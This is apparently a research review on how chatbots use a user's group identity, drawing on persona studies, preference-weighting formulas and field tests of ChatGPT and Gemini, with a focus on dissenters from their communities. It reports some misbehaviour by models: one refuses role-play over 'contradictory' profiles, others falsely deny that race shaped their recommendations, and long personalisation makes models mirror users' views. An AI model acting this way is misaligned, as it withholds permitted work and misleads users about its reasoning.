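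Later studies have not repeated the comparison closely enough to show whether the gap persists in newer models. Nyachhyon and colleagues asked three recent models to write as Nepalis with particular views on migration. The models expressed single traits, such as a motive or a mood, 59 to 77 percent of the time, but all the traits of a persona together only 33 percent of the time. The lower figure could reflect ordinary errors on single traits rather than difficulty combining them. If the models had succeeded on each of the four traits independently at those rates, they would have got all four right between 12 and 35 percent of the time. The test found no difference between personas close to Western attitudes and those with more collectivist Nepali ones, but it was small and compared personas with Western defaults rather than with the views of their own group.

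*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real respondents to Pew's surveys, whose opinions don't always fit their backgrounds. With a description of the person in the prompt, three small models predicted 27 to 29 percent of answers correctly on average, but only 12 to 19 percent on religion. On politics, all three scored 13.8 percent, which suggests that they were giving the same answers for everyone. These figures combine typical and untypical opinions, so they don't test the gap that Liu and colleagues found.

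Chu and colleagues propose to fix the problem through training. Their system converts the description of a person into a compact internal representation, then adjusts it over a simulated dialogue to move it towards the person's real answers and away from the alternatives. Average accuracy rose to between 38 and 41 percent. Chu and colleagues say the gains were largest on religion and politics, but their results support this only for politics, where Llama's accuracy rose from 13.8 to 48.4 percent. On religion, Qwen and Mistral improved by three to six points and Llama got slightly worse, so a former believer would have little reason to expect better answers from this method.

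### When a model rejects the person

Real people have many traits, and a model can lose the unusual ones simply because there are too many to keep track of. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,144 invented people, each with 26 attributes such as religion, sexual orientation, occupation and personality. The researchers sampled combinations of attributes and removed impossible ones, such as a five-year-old accountant. The models took on the role of each person to answer a personality questionnaire, judge 131 moral dilemmas and write a self-introduction.

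Xiao and colleagues found that simulated people who should differ come out alike, which they call "persona collapse". No model's questionnaire answers were spread out like those of 2,058 real Americans. The self-introductions included the person's gender 89 percent of the time and country 86 percent, but social class only 23 percent. The study did not count mentions of religion or sexual orientation.

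The assigned political views explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in answers to the moral dilemmas, whereas Chen and colleagues found exaggerated political differences. A model can therefore ignore a person's stated politics as well as overuse them. Ignoring them may be harmless here, because the dilemmas asked who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, but the study had no human answers to compare with.

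Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to play characters from literature didn't help. Afterward, its answers came close to those of fewer real people, and 84 percent of its answers were the neutral midpoint of the scale. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Chu and colleagues, who trained on survey answers and measured accuracy for each person separately, but it makes training on personas look like an uncertain remedy.

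The paper reports that only one of the eight models, HER-32B, a role-playing model built on Qwen3, sometimes refused to play a person at all, and it does not say how often. The study tested no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. HER-32B refused to play some people with intellectual disabilities on the grounds that it might stereotype them. It also refused to play an accountant because his profile was "contradictory". He had no education, and being both neurotic and disagreeable "might not align with a stable accounting career". The objection about education is fair, but plenty of accountants are anxious and hard to get along with, and the researchers had kept such profiles on purpose.

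## How much evidence about a person should outweigh the group default

An assistant that has information about a user's group must decide how far the user's own words should change its guess about that user. Shrinkage towards the group average solves a simplified version of this problem exactly.

### Weighing statements against the group average

Suppose that members of a group hold positions on some question that vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $t$. Each statement a person makes reveals their position plus a random error with variance $s$, which stands for jokes, careless wording and misreadings by the system. If $\bar x$ is the average of the person's $n$ statements, the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error is

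$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar x + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{t}{t + s/n}$$

Suppose the question is how acceptable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The group's mean is 3, and a user's statements put him at 9. Let $t$ be the variance of views within the group and $s$ the variance of the error in a single statement. If both are 4, one statement has a weight of 0.5 and the estimate is 6. After four statements, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 7.8. If $t$ is wrongly set to 1, which assumes that members hardly differ, the estimate is only 4.2 after one statement and 6 after four.

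| Statements by the user | Estimate with the correct variance ($t = 4$) | Estimate with too low a variance ($t = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 6 |
| 16 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

The weight depends only on $nt/s$, so a system that underestimates within-group variation by a factor of four needs four times as many statements from a dissenter to give them the same weight. Language models may well underestimate this variation. The models that Pothugunta and Lalor studied exaggerated how widely people share the prevailing religious view, and a system that relied on them would set $t$ too low. Setting $t$ too high also causes errors, because a sarcastic remark by a typical member could then move the estimate most of the way to the remark's literal meaning.

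Even with the right value of $t$, shrinkage makes estimates more accurate across the group as a whole but less accurate for dissenters. After one statement, it cuts the expected squared error over the whole group from 4 to 2. But for someone whose true position is 9, it raises it from 4 to 10, because the estimate falls three points short on average.

The formula also works best when positions form a bell curve, but opinion in a community may be distributed quite differently. Suppose that 95 percent of members are at 3 and 5 percent are at 9. The variance is then only about 1.7, and after one statement of 9 the formula gives an estimate of 5, a position that nobody in the community holds. A system that knew about the two camps could compare how likely each was to produce such a statement, and would calculate an 83 percent probability that the user belongs to the smaller camp.

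### What a statement settles

However often the man at his sister's wedding said he sees nothing wrong with being gay, an assistant that followed the formula would still attribute a trace of his community's disapproval to him.

A very clear statement has a small error variance, so it gets more weight. With $s$ at 0.25 instead of 4, a single statement brings the estimate to 8.6. But when people tell an assistant what they value, they are also telling it which values to work from, as well as giving it evidence about themselves. The assistant should use those values rather than blend them with the group's, just as a waiter brings a vegetarian meal to the person who ordered one, even if everyone else at the table eats meat.

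This authority covers a user's own values and aims, but not facts about other people. If the man adds that his parents will take the news well, an assistant has good reason to weigh this against what it knows about such families, because he could be wrong and lose his home as a result. Shrinkage also remains reasonable for matters he hasn't mentioned. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from indirect signals, including demographic attributes.

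People also change their minds, and the formula gives old and new statements the same weight. Suppose a woman made twelve statements at 2 while she was a believer, and four at 9 after she left her religion. With $t$ and $s$ both at 4, the estimate for her is 3.7, while the estimate for a stranger who had made a single statement at 9 would be 6. Guan and colleagues call this problem preference drift and list it among the technical challenges of personalization. It is less of a problem with instructions, since people normally expect the latest one to replace the others.

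The formula covers one question at a time, and dissent on one norm need not predict dissent on others. If positions on two norms have correlation $r$ within a group, the linear prediction for someone who is $k$ standard deviations from the mean on one norm is $rk$ standard deviations from the mean on the other. With a correlation of 0.2, a Catholic who is two standard deviations more permissive than average about contraception would be predicted to be only 0.4 standard deviations more permissive than average about women priests.

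Guan and colleagues represent explicit preferences in a way that can keep norms apart. Each user $u$ has a vector $p^u$ with one number between −1 and 1 for every dimension on which answers differ. Each answer $y$, given in a context $c$, has a vector of ratings $r(y \mid c)$ on the same dimensions, and the user's overall judgment of it is

$$R^u(y \mid c) = (p^u)^{\mathrm T}\, r(y \mid c)$$

Answers can be rated on two dimensions, how much religious content they have and how strongly they endorse the ban on contraception. A Catholic who goes to Mass and uses contraception might have the preference vector (0.6, −0.8), and a member who accepts the teaching might have (0.6, 0.8). An answer's score for a user is the dot product of its rating and the user's vector. A religious answer that endorses the ban, rated (1, 1), scores −0.2 for her and 1.4 for the other member. A secular answer rated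 (0, 0) scores zero for both. A religious answer that doesn't endorse the ban, rated (1, 0), scores 0.6 for her, the highest of the three. A system that placed its users on a single scale from secular to devout couldn't find this answer for her.

Some benchmarks encourage systems to infer more than this. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) generates preferences for invented users from their backgrounds and life events. It then adds "generalized preferences", different ones that a system can deduce from the originals. Such deductions make sense when users give their reasons. A woman who objects to a rule because it treats women unequally probably objects to similar rules. Deductions are riskier when the system has to guess the reason. Even preferences about style can vary by topic. *EXACT* (2026) describes one person for whom slang and humour suited some texts and formality suited others.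 Case studies like this use little data, though, and there were only ten examples for another user.

### What demographics add to a person's own record

Most of the evidence on whether group labels help predict individuals comes from people who rate texts, because each rater leaves a record of judgments. In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and three colleagues published *The ecological fallacy in annotation*, named after the mistake of assuming that a group's pattern holds for each of its members. They added separate layers for demographic groups, such as people aged 25 to 34, to a model that predicts toxicity ratings. The model was no more accurate than one without these layers or one that assigned people to groups at random.

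In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) went on to combine several attributes. They trained Llama 3 8B on 2,614 Americans' ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. Along with each text, the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the rater, both, or neither.

When the model predicted new ratings by people in its training data, demographics helped somewhat, and the ID number helped much more. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference. For people outside the training data, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

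To find out why demographics had helped at all for familiar raters, the researchers compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters who shared a common combination. Most of the gain came from the unique raters, and the others showed no consistent gain. So the model had mainly used the profile to identify a person whose ratings it had already seen.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, came to a different conclusion. They used richer profiles of seven or eight attributes, including political ideology, sexuality and, in one dataset, how important religion was to the person. Their best demographic model reached F1 scores of 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxic comments, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model with a separate output for each person. They argue that people often had about 20 ratings or fewer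 in the training data, too few to train a separate output. They also argue that the 2023 study found no benefit because it had a similar design.

The recognition effect may also partly explain their result. They separated the training and test texts but not the people, and nearly everyone in the hate speech test had also appeared in training. With seven attributes, many profiles could have been unique. But their point about sparse data is sound and agrees with the shrinkage formula, which gives little weight to a few noisy observations. A system that learns about each person without using what it has learned about others will do badly at first.

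Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tried to explain such conflicting results by randomly splitting a hate speech dataset into training and test sets 1,400 times. Demographics tended to help more when raters agreed with each other in the training data but disagreed in the test data, when there was more training data, and when the demographic combinations in the test data had also occurred in training. Simply adding demographics to a prompt made predictions worse in five of the six pairings of three models with two datasets.

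Cai and Zafarani propose using demographics selectively. Their system first scores a text without them and measures its own uncertainty $u$, from 0 when it is sure of the label to 1 when all labels seem equally likely. It then adds a demographic correction $\mathbf r$ to the text-only scores $\mathbf z^{\text{text}}$:

$$\mathbf z = \mathbf z^{\text{text}} + \sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right)\mathbf r$$

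The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so the correction has little effect while uncertainty is well below the threshold $\tau$. $T$ sets how sharply the correction takes effect. The best version raised AUC, the chance that a model ranks a hateful text above a harmless one, from 71.6 to 75.7 percent on one dataset, but only from 87.1 to 87.4 percent on the other, where all the raters in the test were new. An assistant could apply the same principle to a user's own words and give group information less weight once the user has spoken clearly.

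Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer another reason for the conflict, which is that researchers try to predict different things. They divide person $j$'s judgment of text $i$ into three parts:

$$y_i^j = c(x_i) + \delta(x_i, z_i^j) + \varepsilon_i^j$$

Here $c$ is how people in general would judge the text $x_i$, $\delta$ is the shift expected from the person's demographic profile $z_i^j$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the profile doesn't explain. Averaging over many people nearly eliminates $\varepsilon$ but leaves the demographic shifts.

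Their results fit this account. When they told models about each rater's demographics, balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on offensive and inoffensive texts) hardly changed for individual judgments, from 58.7 to at most 58.9 percent. But the squared error in predicting the whole population's average judgment fell by about a third. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation between people who judged the same text. So demographics could help a developer predict how a million people will react to a message, but be nearly useless to an assistant talking to one of them.

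Demographics could well matter more for some questions that concern dissenters. All these studies asked people to judge texts, and countries differ far more on sexual morality than these raters did on offensiveness. A label that explains more of the variation deserves more weight at the start of a conversation. However, an assumption based on that label will also be further from a dissenter's views, so the dissenter will have more to correct.

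A wrong label can also do more harm than a correct one does good. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict where 1,000 people would go next. Adding their demographics brought no detectable gain, even when the model had no record of their movements (accuracy was 2.6 percent without demographics and 2.4 percent with them). But accuracy fell from 20.4 to 15 percent when each person's profile was replaced with someone else's. The study tested predictions about movement rather than belief, but predictions about a former believer could also get worse if a system still labels that person as a member.

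### When examples don't personalize a model

If a person's own record is better evidence than a label, we might expect a language model to learn what they value from examples of their choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 132 people who had each made 40 decisions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many dependents they had. The researchers showed eight models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple predictors, a decision tree and a small neural network, to the same 20 decisions.

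| Predictor | Correct without the person's decisions (%) | Correct with 20 of them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4 |

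Random guessing would be right half the time. On average, the language models were right 58.6 percent of the time without the examples and 58.4 percent with them, so the examples didn't help. Simple predictors did much better with the same 20 decisions, so the examples must have contained enough information to make better predictions.

The language models also did poorly at predicting how people typically choose. In another experiment, the researchers pooled 30 decisions from each person and trained predictors on them using only information about the two patients, not about who made the decision. A decision tree correctly predicted 77.6 percent of the remaining choices, and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted 76.7 percent. These figures come from a slightly different test, but they suggest that most of the language models' shortfall came from misjudging typical choices.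 Information about the individual probably added about five percentage points at most.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn more from examples. The task also favoured the simple predictors because three numbers described everything relevant about each patient. A decision tree couldn't advise someone about a wedding. The researchers didn't test whether a model would do better if people explained their priorities in words, for example by saying that they cared more about a patient's children than about the patient's drinking. A dissenter may be safer stating their priorities plainly than relying on an assistant to infer them from a long history.

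### The case for learning preferences person by person

To train an assistant, developers commonly combine annotators' choices into a reward model, which scores answers by the same standard for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer careful qualifications, the assistant learns to be direct and serves the 40 percent less well. When three unrelated preferences each divide people 60 to 40, about 78 percent of people are in the minority on at least one.

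Gârbacea describes personalization as a Pareto improvement, a change from which some people gain and nobody loses. She cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better than others. But the claim that nobody loses holds only if the system correctly identifies what each user wants, because wrong guesses would harm members of the majority too. Dissenters have more to gain than most, because a record of an individual can include a combination that is rare in their group, such as loving hymns and rejecting the church's views on marriage.

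A new user has no record, so $n$ is zero and the formula returns the group mean. A system that learns about individuals therefore still needs a default to begin with, but it may not need it for long. In the example with $t$ and $s$ at 4, the expected squared error is 4 before the user has said anything, 2 after one statement, 1 after three and 0.8 after four. The first statement removes half the original error and the fourth only a twentieth. Gârbacea suggests that systems ask the questions that would reveal the most about a user's preferences, which could make the first answers even more informative, though a user who fears exposure may not want to answer.

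An assistant that learns from one person's approval may also learn to flatter them. The man at the wedding might rate an answer highly because it respects his view of himself, or because it assures him that his father will come round, and the rating doesn't show which. Gârbacea accepts that personalization can lead to filter bubbles and manipulation, and proposes to keep it within safety constraints that apply to everyone. Guan and colleagues also put honesty ahead of personal preferences. That is the right order, but to follow it a system would have to separate what a user values from what he would like to be true, and most ratings reflect both.

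The hardest objection is that a community's pressure can shape what people say they want. A woman may say she doesn't want a seat on her mosque's board because she has heard since childhood that women don't belong there, or because her husband reads her messages. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people have fitted them to their limited options. But an assistant needs a reason to suspect pressure in her case before it discounts her words. If its only reason is her religion, it is again judging her by her group, since it would presumably believe a secular woman who said she didn't want to join a board.

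The assistant can tell her that some mosques have women on their boards, in case she didn't know, and otherwise help her with what she asked. If she says a year later that she wants to stand for election, it should work from that statement and not average it with the old one.

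## What deployed chatbots do with group identity, and what users want

Most experiments on group labels use invented users, or real people whom a researcher describes to a model. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied people with their own chatbot accounts. In April and May 2025, they surveyed 1,200 Americans about when a chatbot should tailor its answers, and had 800 people ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts 13 standard questions. Both samples had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and neither study asked about religion.

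### Who wants tailoring

Each survey participant saw 20 of 60 typical chatbot questions and ticked the ones they wanted a personalized answer to. Participants most often wanted personalization for "What should I make for dinner tonight?" (66 percent) and least often for help with Python code (21 percent). For each ticked question, they chose which of their characteristics the chatbot should consider. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about generic answers and about stereotyping.

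| Group | Questions to tailor by race (%) | Questions to tailor by gender (%) | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 16.7 | – | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White participants | 11.1 | – | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | – | 23.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | – | 19.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Black participants wanted race-based answers more often than White participants did, but still for only about one question in six. A developer who tailored every answer to Black users by race would give them something they hadn't asked for on about five questions in six. Preferences also varied by task. For haircuts, 25 percent of participants wanted the chatbot to consider race.

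### The personalization double bind

The philosopher Sukaina Hirji uses the term "oppressive double bind" for situations where every option a person has contributes to their oppression. Wang and colleagues apply the idea to Black users and women who must choose between generic and tailored answers. They compare the generic answers to indirect discrimination and the stereotyped ones to direct discrimination.

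The worry scores show why this choice is harder for some groups. With personalization turned on, average worry falls from 4.8 to 3.6 among White participants and from 5.3 to 3.6 among men. Black participants and women worry more under either setting, and turning personalization on barely changes their averages, which go from 6.2 to 6.4 for Black participants and from 5.7 to 5.6 for women.

The survey's wording probably widened the racial gap in worry about generic answers. Before rating that worry, participants read that internet users tend to be "more educated, suburban, wealthy, and Asian or White" and that default answers may suit this mainstream user, which clearly implied that those answers may suit Black users less well. The question about stereotyping had no such introduction, yet it showed a larger racial difference.

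Despite these worries, more than half of the people in all four groups said they would turn on each of the four kinds of personalization in the survey. A company that looked only at its users' settings would therefore see no problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that privacy concerns, which every group shared, may have outweighed the fear of stereotyping.

The woman who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness can face the same dilemma over religion, because a single switch controls both whether the chatbot uses information about her background and whether it treats her as if she shares her family's beliefs.

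### What real accounts returned

In the field study, 400 people used ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini and 400 used Gemini 2.0 Flash. They turned personalization on, started a new chat for each question and pasted the answers into a survey. In nine of the questions, they asked for recommendations for things such as films, haircuts, credit cards or neighbourhoods.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared chatbots' answers in people's own accounts with answers from the same models without any account. The answers varied a great deal between accounts. When asked to name companies the user might like, GPT-4o mini listed Tesla 93 percent of the time without an account and 35 percent in people's own accounts. But this variety doesn't show that the answers suited the users. The field study measured personalization as the share of recommendations outside the five most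 common ones, so even a random suggestion counted as personalized if it was outside those five.

Very little of the variety followed race or gender. Most of the 22 preregistered comparisons showed no significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods, and preliminary evidence suggested that women got cards with lower fees and areas with lower incomes. The study had 100 people from each of the four groups per chatbot, so it could have missed small differences.

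Some answers were more uniform than users wanted. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people, Ethiopian food to four and Vietnamese food to one.

Only the dating-app question relates to sexual orientation. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, but only 2 of them identified as queer men. Gemini recommended it to 4 people, none of whom identified as queer men. Some men may not have reported their orientation in the survey, but this is unlikely to explain most of the mismatch.

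ChatGPT also missed most of the people who might have wanted such a suggestion. It recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer users, or 18 percent. At least 46 of its 60 Grindr recommendations went to users who were not queer, or about 14 percent of those users. So being queer made little difference to whether someone got such an app. The same model never suggested these apps without an account, so something in the accounts or in ChatGPT's interface prompted the suggestions, but Wang and colleagues could not tell what.

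### Simulated identities exaggerate the differences

For comparison, the researchers simulated users in two common ways, either by giving the model a name typical of a group or by adding a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". With the added sentence, GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98 percent of men and no women. It recommended *Black Panther* to every Black user and 6 percent of White users. If recommendations on the real ChatGPT accounts had followed this pattern, about 212 of the 400 people would have got *Black Panther*, but only one did.

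Ordinary accounts may seldom give a model a list of the user's demographics. This weakens any laboratory finding that depends on such a list, including much of the evidence that models pull answers towards an average group member. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that written profiles made answers to most recommendation questions more varied than those in real accounts, while adding other people's old chats made them less varied.

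The simulations and the field study are not quite comparable, though. A person who writes "Keep in mind that I am Black" is asking the chatbot to take race into account, while the people in the field study had only asked for a film. If they had added the same sentence, they might well have got *Black Panther* too. Dissenters often have to mention their group, because their question makes no sense otherwise. The man who asks how to get through his sister's wedding has to mention his family's religion, so the simulations may better predict how a chatbot would answer him.

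Models are also poor substitutes for users in judging answers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four models as judges of whether real people had been satisfied with parts of personalized research reports, and found that none did significantly better than always giving the most common verdict. A developer who tests tailoring only on simulated users can therefore misjudge both how the system will treat people and whether they will like it.

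### Stereotyped recommendations

The "keep in mind" sentence comes from *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for advice on universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as an organization that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

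Stated race had a large effect on recommendations, associations had a smaller effect, and dialect had little or none. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, which suggests that the default already suited them.

The researchers also asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. For Black users of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the recommended neighbourhoods were on average 47 percent Black when the model answered yes and 18 percent when it answered no, compared with 11 percent when the request contained no clue to race. The "no" answers were therefore often misleading, and this was true of every model for Black, Hispanic and Asian users.

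Even users who asked for race to count got a narrow selection. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users contained only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents. Models also linked race to values, describing neighbourhoods for Hispanic and Asian users as "tight-knit" and "traditional" when those users stated their race. Such neighbourhoods would be a very poor recommendation for someone trying to leave a tight-knit, traditional community.

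Kantharuban and colleagues chose their hints by prompting the same models for associations with each race, so the hints were unusually strong. The models they tested are also old.

Informal tests in 2026 on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 suggest that newer models act on an inferred identity only for some kinds of question. In one test, an invented user talked about Aspen and boarding school, and another about double shifts and a hard-to-heat apartment. Gemini estimated that the first earned $800,000 to $1 million a year and the second about $85,000. But when both asked the same question about what salary to seek, it recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second.

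Requests for books went differently. Messages with emojis and exclamation marks tended to get romances, while blunt ones tended to get science fiction and thrillers. The tester guessed that training had taught the models not to use identity where this would look like discrimination, but to use it where it could pass for personal taste. The tests were small, and a cheerful book may suit a cheerful message regardless of who wrote the message. None of the tests covered religion, and using a person's religion to advise them on how to behave at a sister's wedding could look like discrimination or pass for personal taste.

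### Advice after a user discloses autism

The clearest evidence of how advice changes once a user states an identity comes from a study of autism, although autism is not a community with norms in the way a church is. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) turned 12 stereotypes about autistic people into everyday dilemmas with two options. In one, colleagues invite a tired user for drinks, and the user asks whether to join them or go home. The researchers first checked that the models changed their advice when a user claimed the stereotypical trait or its opposite. They then compared the models' advice with and without a sentence such as "I am autistic" in the request. Six models gave 345,000 answers in all.

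Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations 74.4 percent of the time when the user had disclosed autism and 15.5 percent when the user had not. Across the six models tested, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Their advice changed little in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

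The models did more than treat "autistic" as another word for "introverted" or "uninterested in romance". If that were all they did, disclosing autism should have changed their advice most in the same dilemmas where stating one of those traits did. This held for some stereotypes, but the average correlation for each model was only between 0.01 and 0.33. Some of the shift may have been a general caution towards anyone with the label. Similar caution could lead a model to tell a gay user from a religious family to stay quiet whether or not his relatives would mind, but none of these studies tested that.

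Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults examples of a model's advice, and they disagreed about it. One was furious that the model had advised against asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. Several valued protection from burnout. One who objected to the stereotypes said the advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Participants also thought better of a recommendation after reading the model's reasons for it, which is worrying when persuasive reasons rest on a wrong assumption.

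Ignoring the disclosure wouldn't have satisfied them either, since people mention autism because they expect it to matter. All but one leaned towards disclosing it when asking for personal advice, though some preferred to describe a relevant trait or need instead of giving the label. Petrova (2026), in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, notes that the experiment used one blunt sentence and a forced choice, and that real users might explain themselves in more detail. Dissenters can also describe their situation instead of naming their group, since "I can't drink in front of my parents" tells an assistant more than the name of a religion and leaves less to assume.

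### Why user controls fell short

At the time of the field study, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that users could read and edit. Sixty-eight percent of the ChatGPT users did not know the list existed. Among those who had memories in it, 55 percent did not know. After reviewing their lists, 23 percent wanted to change something for privacy reasons and 36 percent thought they might. One participant said nothing in the list was true.

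At that point, 91 percent said they would use the memory feature. At the end of the study, after seeing the personalized answers, only 26 percent chose to keep personalization on. Wang and colleagues conclude that experience changes people's minds more than information does. But the first question asked whether people would use the feature, while the second offered instructions for turning it off. Participants also had to turn personalization on for the study, and some may have wanted their old settings back.

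ChatGPT didn't reliably report whether it had a user's name. When asked, it told 39 percent of people who had entered their name in its settings that it didn't know their name. Among those who hadn't entered one, it gave 24 percent (36 people) a name anyway, and the name was wrong for 15 of them. A former believer therefore has little reason to trust a chatbot's answer about whether it is treating her as a member of her old religion.

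Written instructions were also difficult to use. When survey respondents told a chatbot what to personalize, 22 percent ruled out work and 9 percent wanted personalization only for work. Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software projects, found that participants were somewhat more aware of how personalization worked. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between chats, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. These participants tended to prefer memory limited to one project over memory about themselves.

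### From saved notes to whole chat histories

The lack of group differences in 2025 is less reassuring now that ChatGPT can draw on a user's full conversation history as well as saved memories. In the field study, 162 of the 400 ChatGPT users had no saved memories, so the chatbot had little information for tailoring its answers to them. An account with two years of accessible conversations contains many more clues to the user's religion, family and sexuality.

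The 2,050 ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied came from conversations with 22,971 user messages, so only about 9 percent of messages had led to a saved memory. The researchers trained other models to imitate how ChatGPT saves memories and found that saving one for every message would reveal even more sensitive information. About half of the real memories already recorded the user's state of mind, such as a fear, a wish or a belief. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 ChatGPT memories from 766 users and classed 62 percent of the health disclosures as socio-demographic proxies (background details) rather than, for example, habits.

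A full chat history is also harder to correct than a list of saved notes. The woman who asked for Ramadan recipes for her mother's visit could once have deleted a note that called her Muslim, but now the recipe request may still influence later answers. Writing about autism, Wohn and colleagues similarly say that personalization from chat history takes less effort than writing a profile but gives users less precise control.

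Longer histories could also replace stereotyping with excessive agreement. TUN's *Personalized AI Chatbots Risk Becoming Yes-Men* describes a study at MIT and Penn State in which personalization over long conversations made models more likely to mirror a user's opinions and less likely to point out mistakes. If an assistant had learned to agree with the woman who wants her mosque to admit women to its board, it might leave out the arguments she will have to answer.

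## LGBT users in conservative religious communities and countries

Many gay, bisexual and transgender people belong to communities that disapprove of them. An assistant can fail these users by adopting the community's disapproval and treating their sexuality as a problem for faith or family to solve. It can also fail them by assuming that they live in a tolerant society, can safely come out, and want to do so or leave their community.

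### Two opposite errors

The first error is to assume the user shares the group's values. The second is to misjudge the people around the user, and often what the user wants as well. Developers who correct one can easily cause the other. A model trained mostly on American feedback may tell a teenager in Kabul to be true to himself. If its developers then train it to respect Afghan culture, it may tell him that his feelings conflict with that culture, which he already knows.

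As with the man at his sister's wedding, an assistant can avoid both errors by using what it knows about the community only to predict how others will react. The user's parents may well be typical members even though he isn't, so the group average is a reasonable first guess about them.

A small chance of a bad reaction can be enough to justify a warning. Suppose that telling his parents would go badly with probability $p$, at a cost $H$ to him, and that staying silent when they would have accepted him costs $C$. Silence is then the better choice whenever

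$$pH > (1-p)C$$

If a bad reaction is 20 times as bad as needless silence, silence is better once the probability $p$ of a bad reaction exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. An assistant that knows only the religion of a user's parents may have good reason to warn him, even if most such parents would eventually accept him. But only he can say how much staying silent hurts him, and he knows things about his parents that would change the estimate of $p$.

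### How a stated religion changed support for gay people

On 3 February 2024, Vicsek and colleagues sent eight anti-gay statements to OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and to Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini. Five said that being gay is wrong, immoral, a sin, impossible to justify or not normal. The other three said that gay people should not have equal rights, marry or adopt children. The researchers sent each statement alone and with each of four introductions, which said that the user lived in Russia, lived in Saudi Arabia, was an Orthodox Christian or was a conservative Muslim. They sent every version ten times to each chatbot, which gave 800 answers.

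They then sorted the text of the answers by how much it supported LGBT people. Support was explicit if the chatbot expressed it as its own view or as a fact, for example by calling homosexuality a natural variation. The table gives the percentage of words that expressed explicit support and the average number of such words per answer, calculated from the study's word counts.

| Stated background | ChatGPT, % of words | ChatGPT, words per answer | Bard, % of words | Bard, words per answer |
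|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 24 | 54 | 71 |
| Russia | 11 | 18 | 54 | 121 |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | 15 | 53 | 98 |
| Orthodox Christian | 8 | 13 | 28 | 62 |
| Conservative Muslim | 8 | 13 | 28 | 47 |

ChatGPT and Bard both gave less explicit support when the user stated a religion. When the user stated a country, ChatGPT's support fell by less, while Bard gave longer answers with the same share of support, so the total amount rose. Arguments from human rights and the harm of discrimination made up 20 percent of Bard's words when the user gave no personal details, 24 percent when the user named a country, and about 5 percent when the user named a religion. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that people more readily discuss countries in terms of human rights and religions in terms of cultural values.

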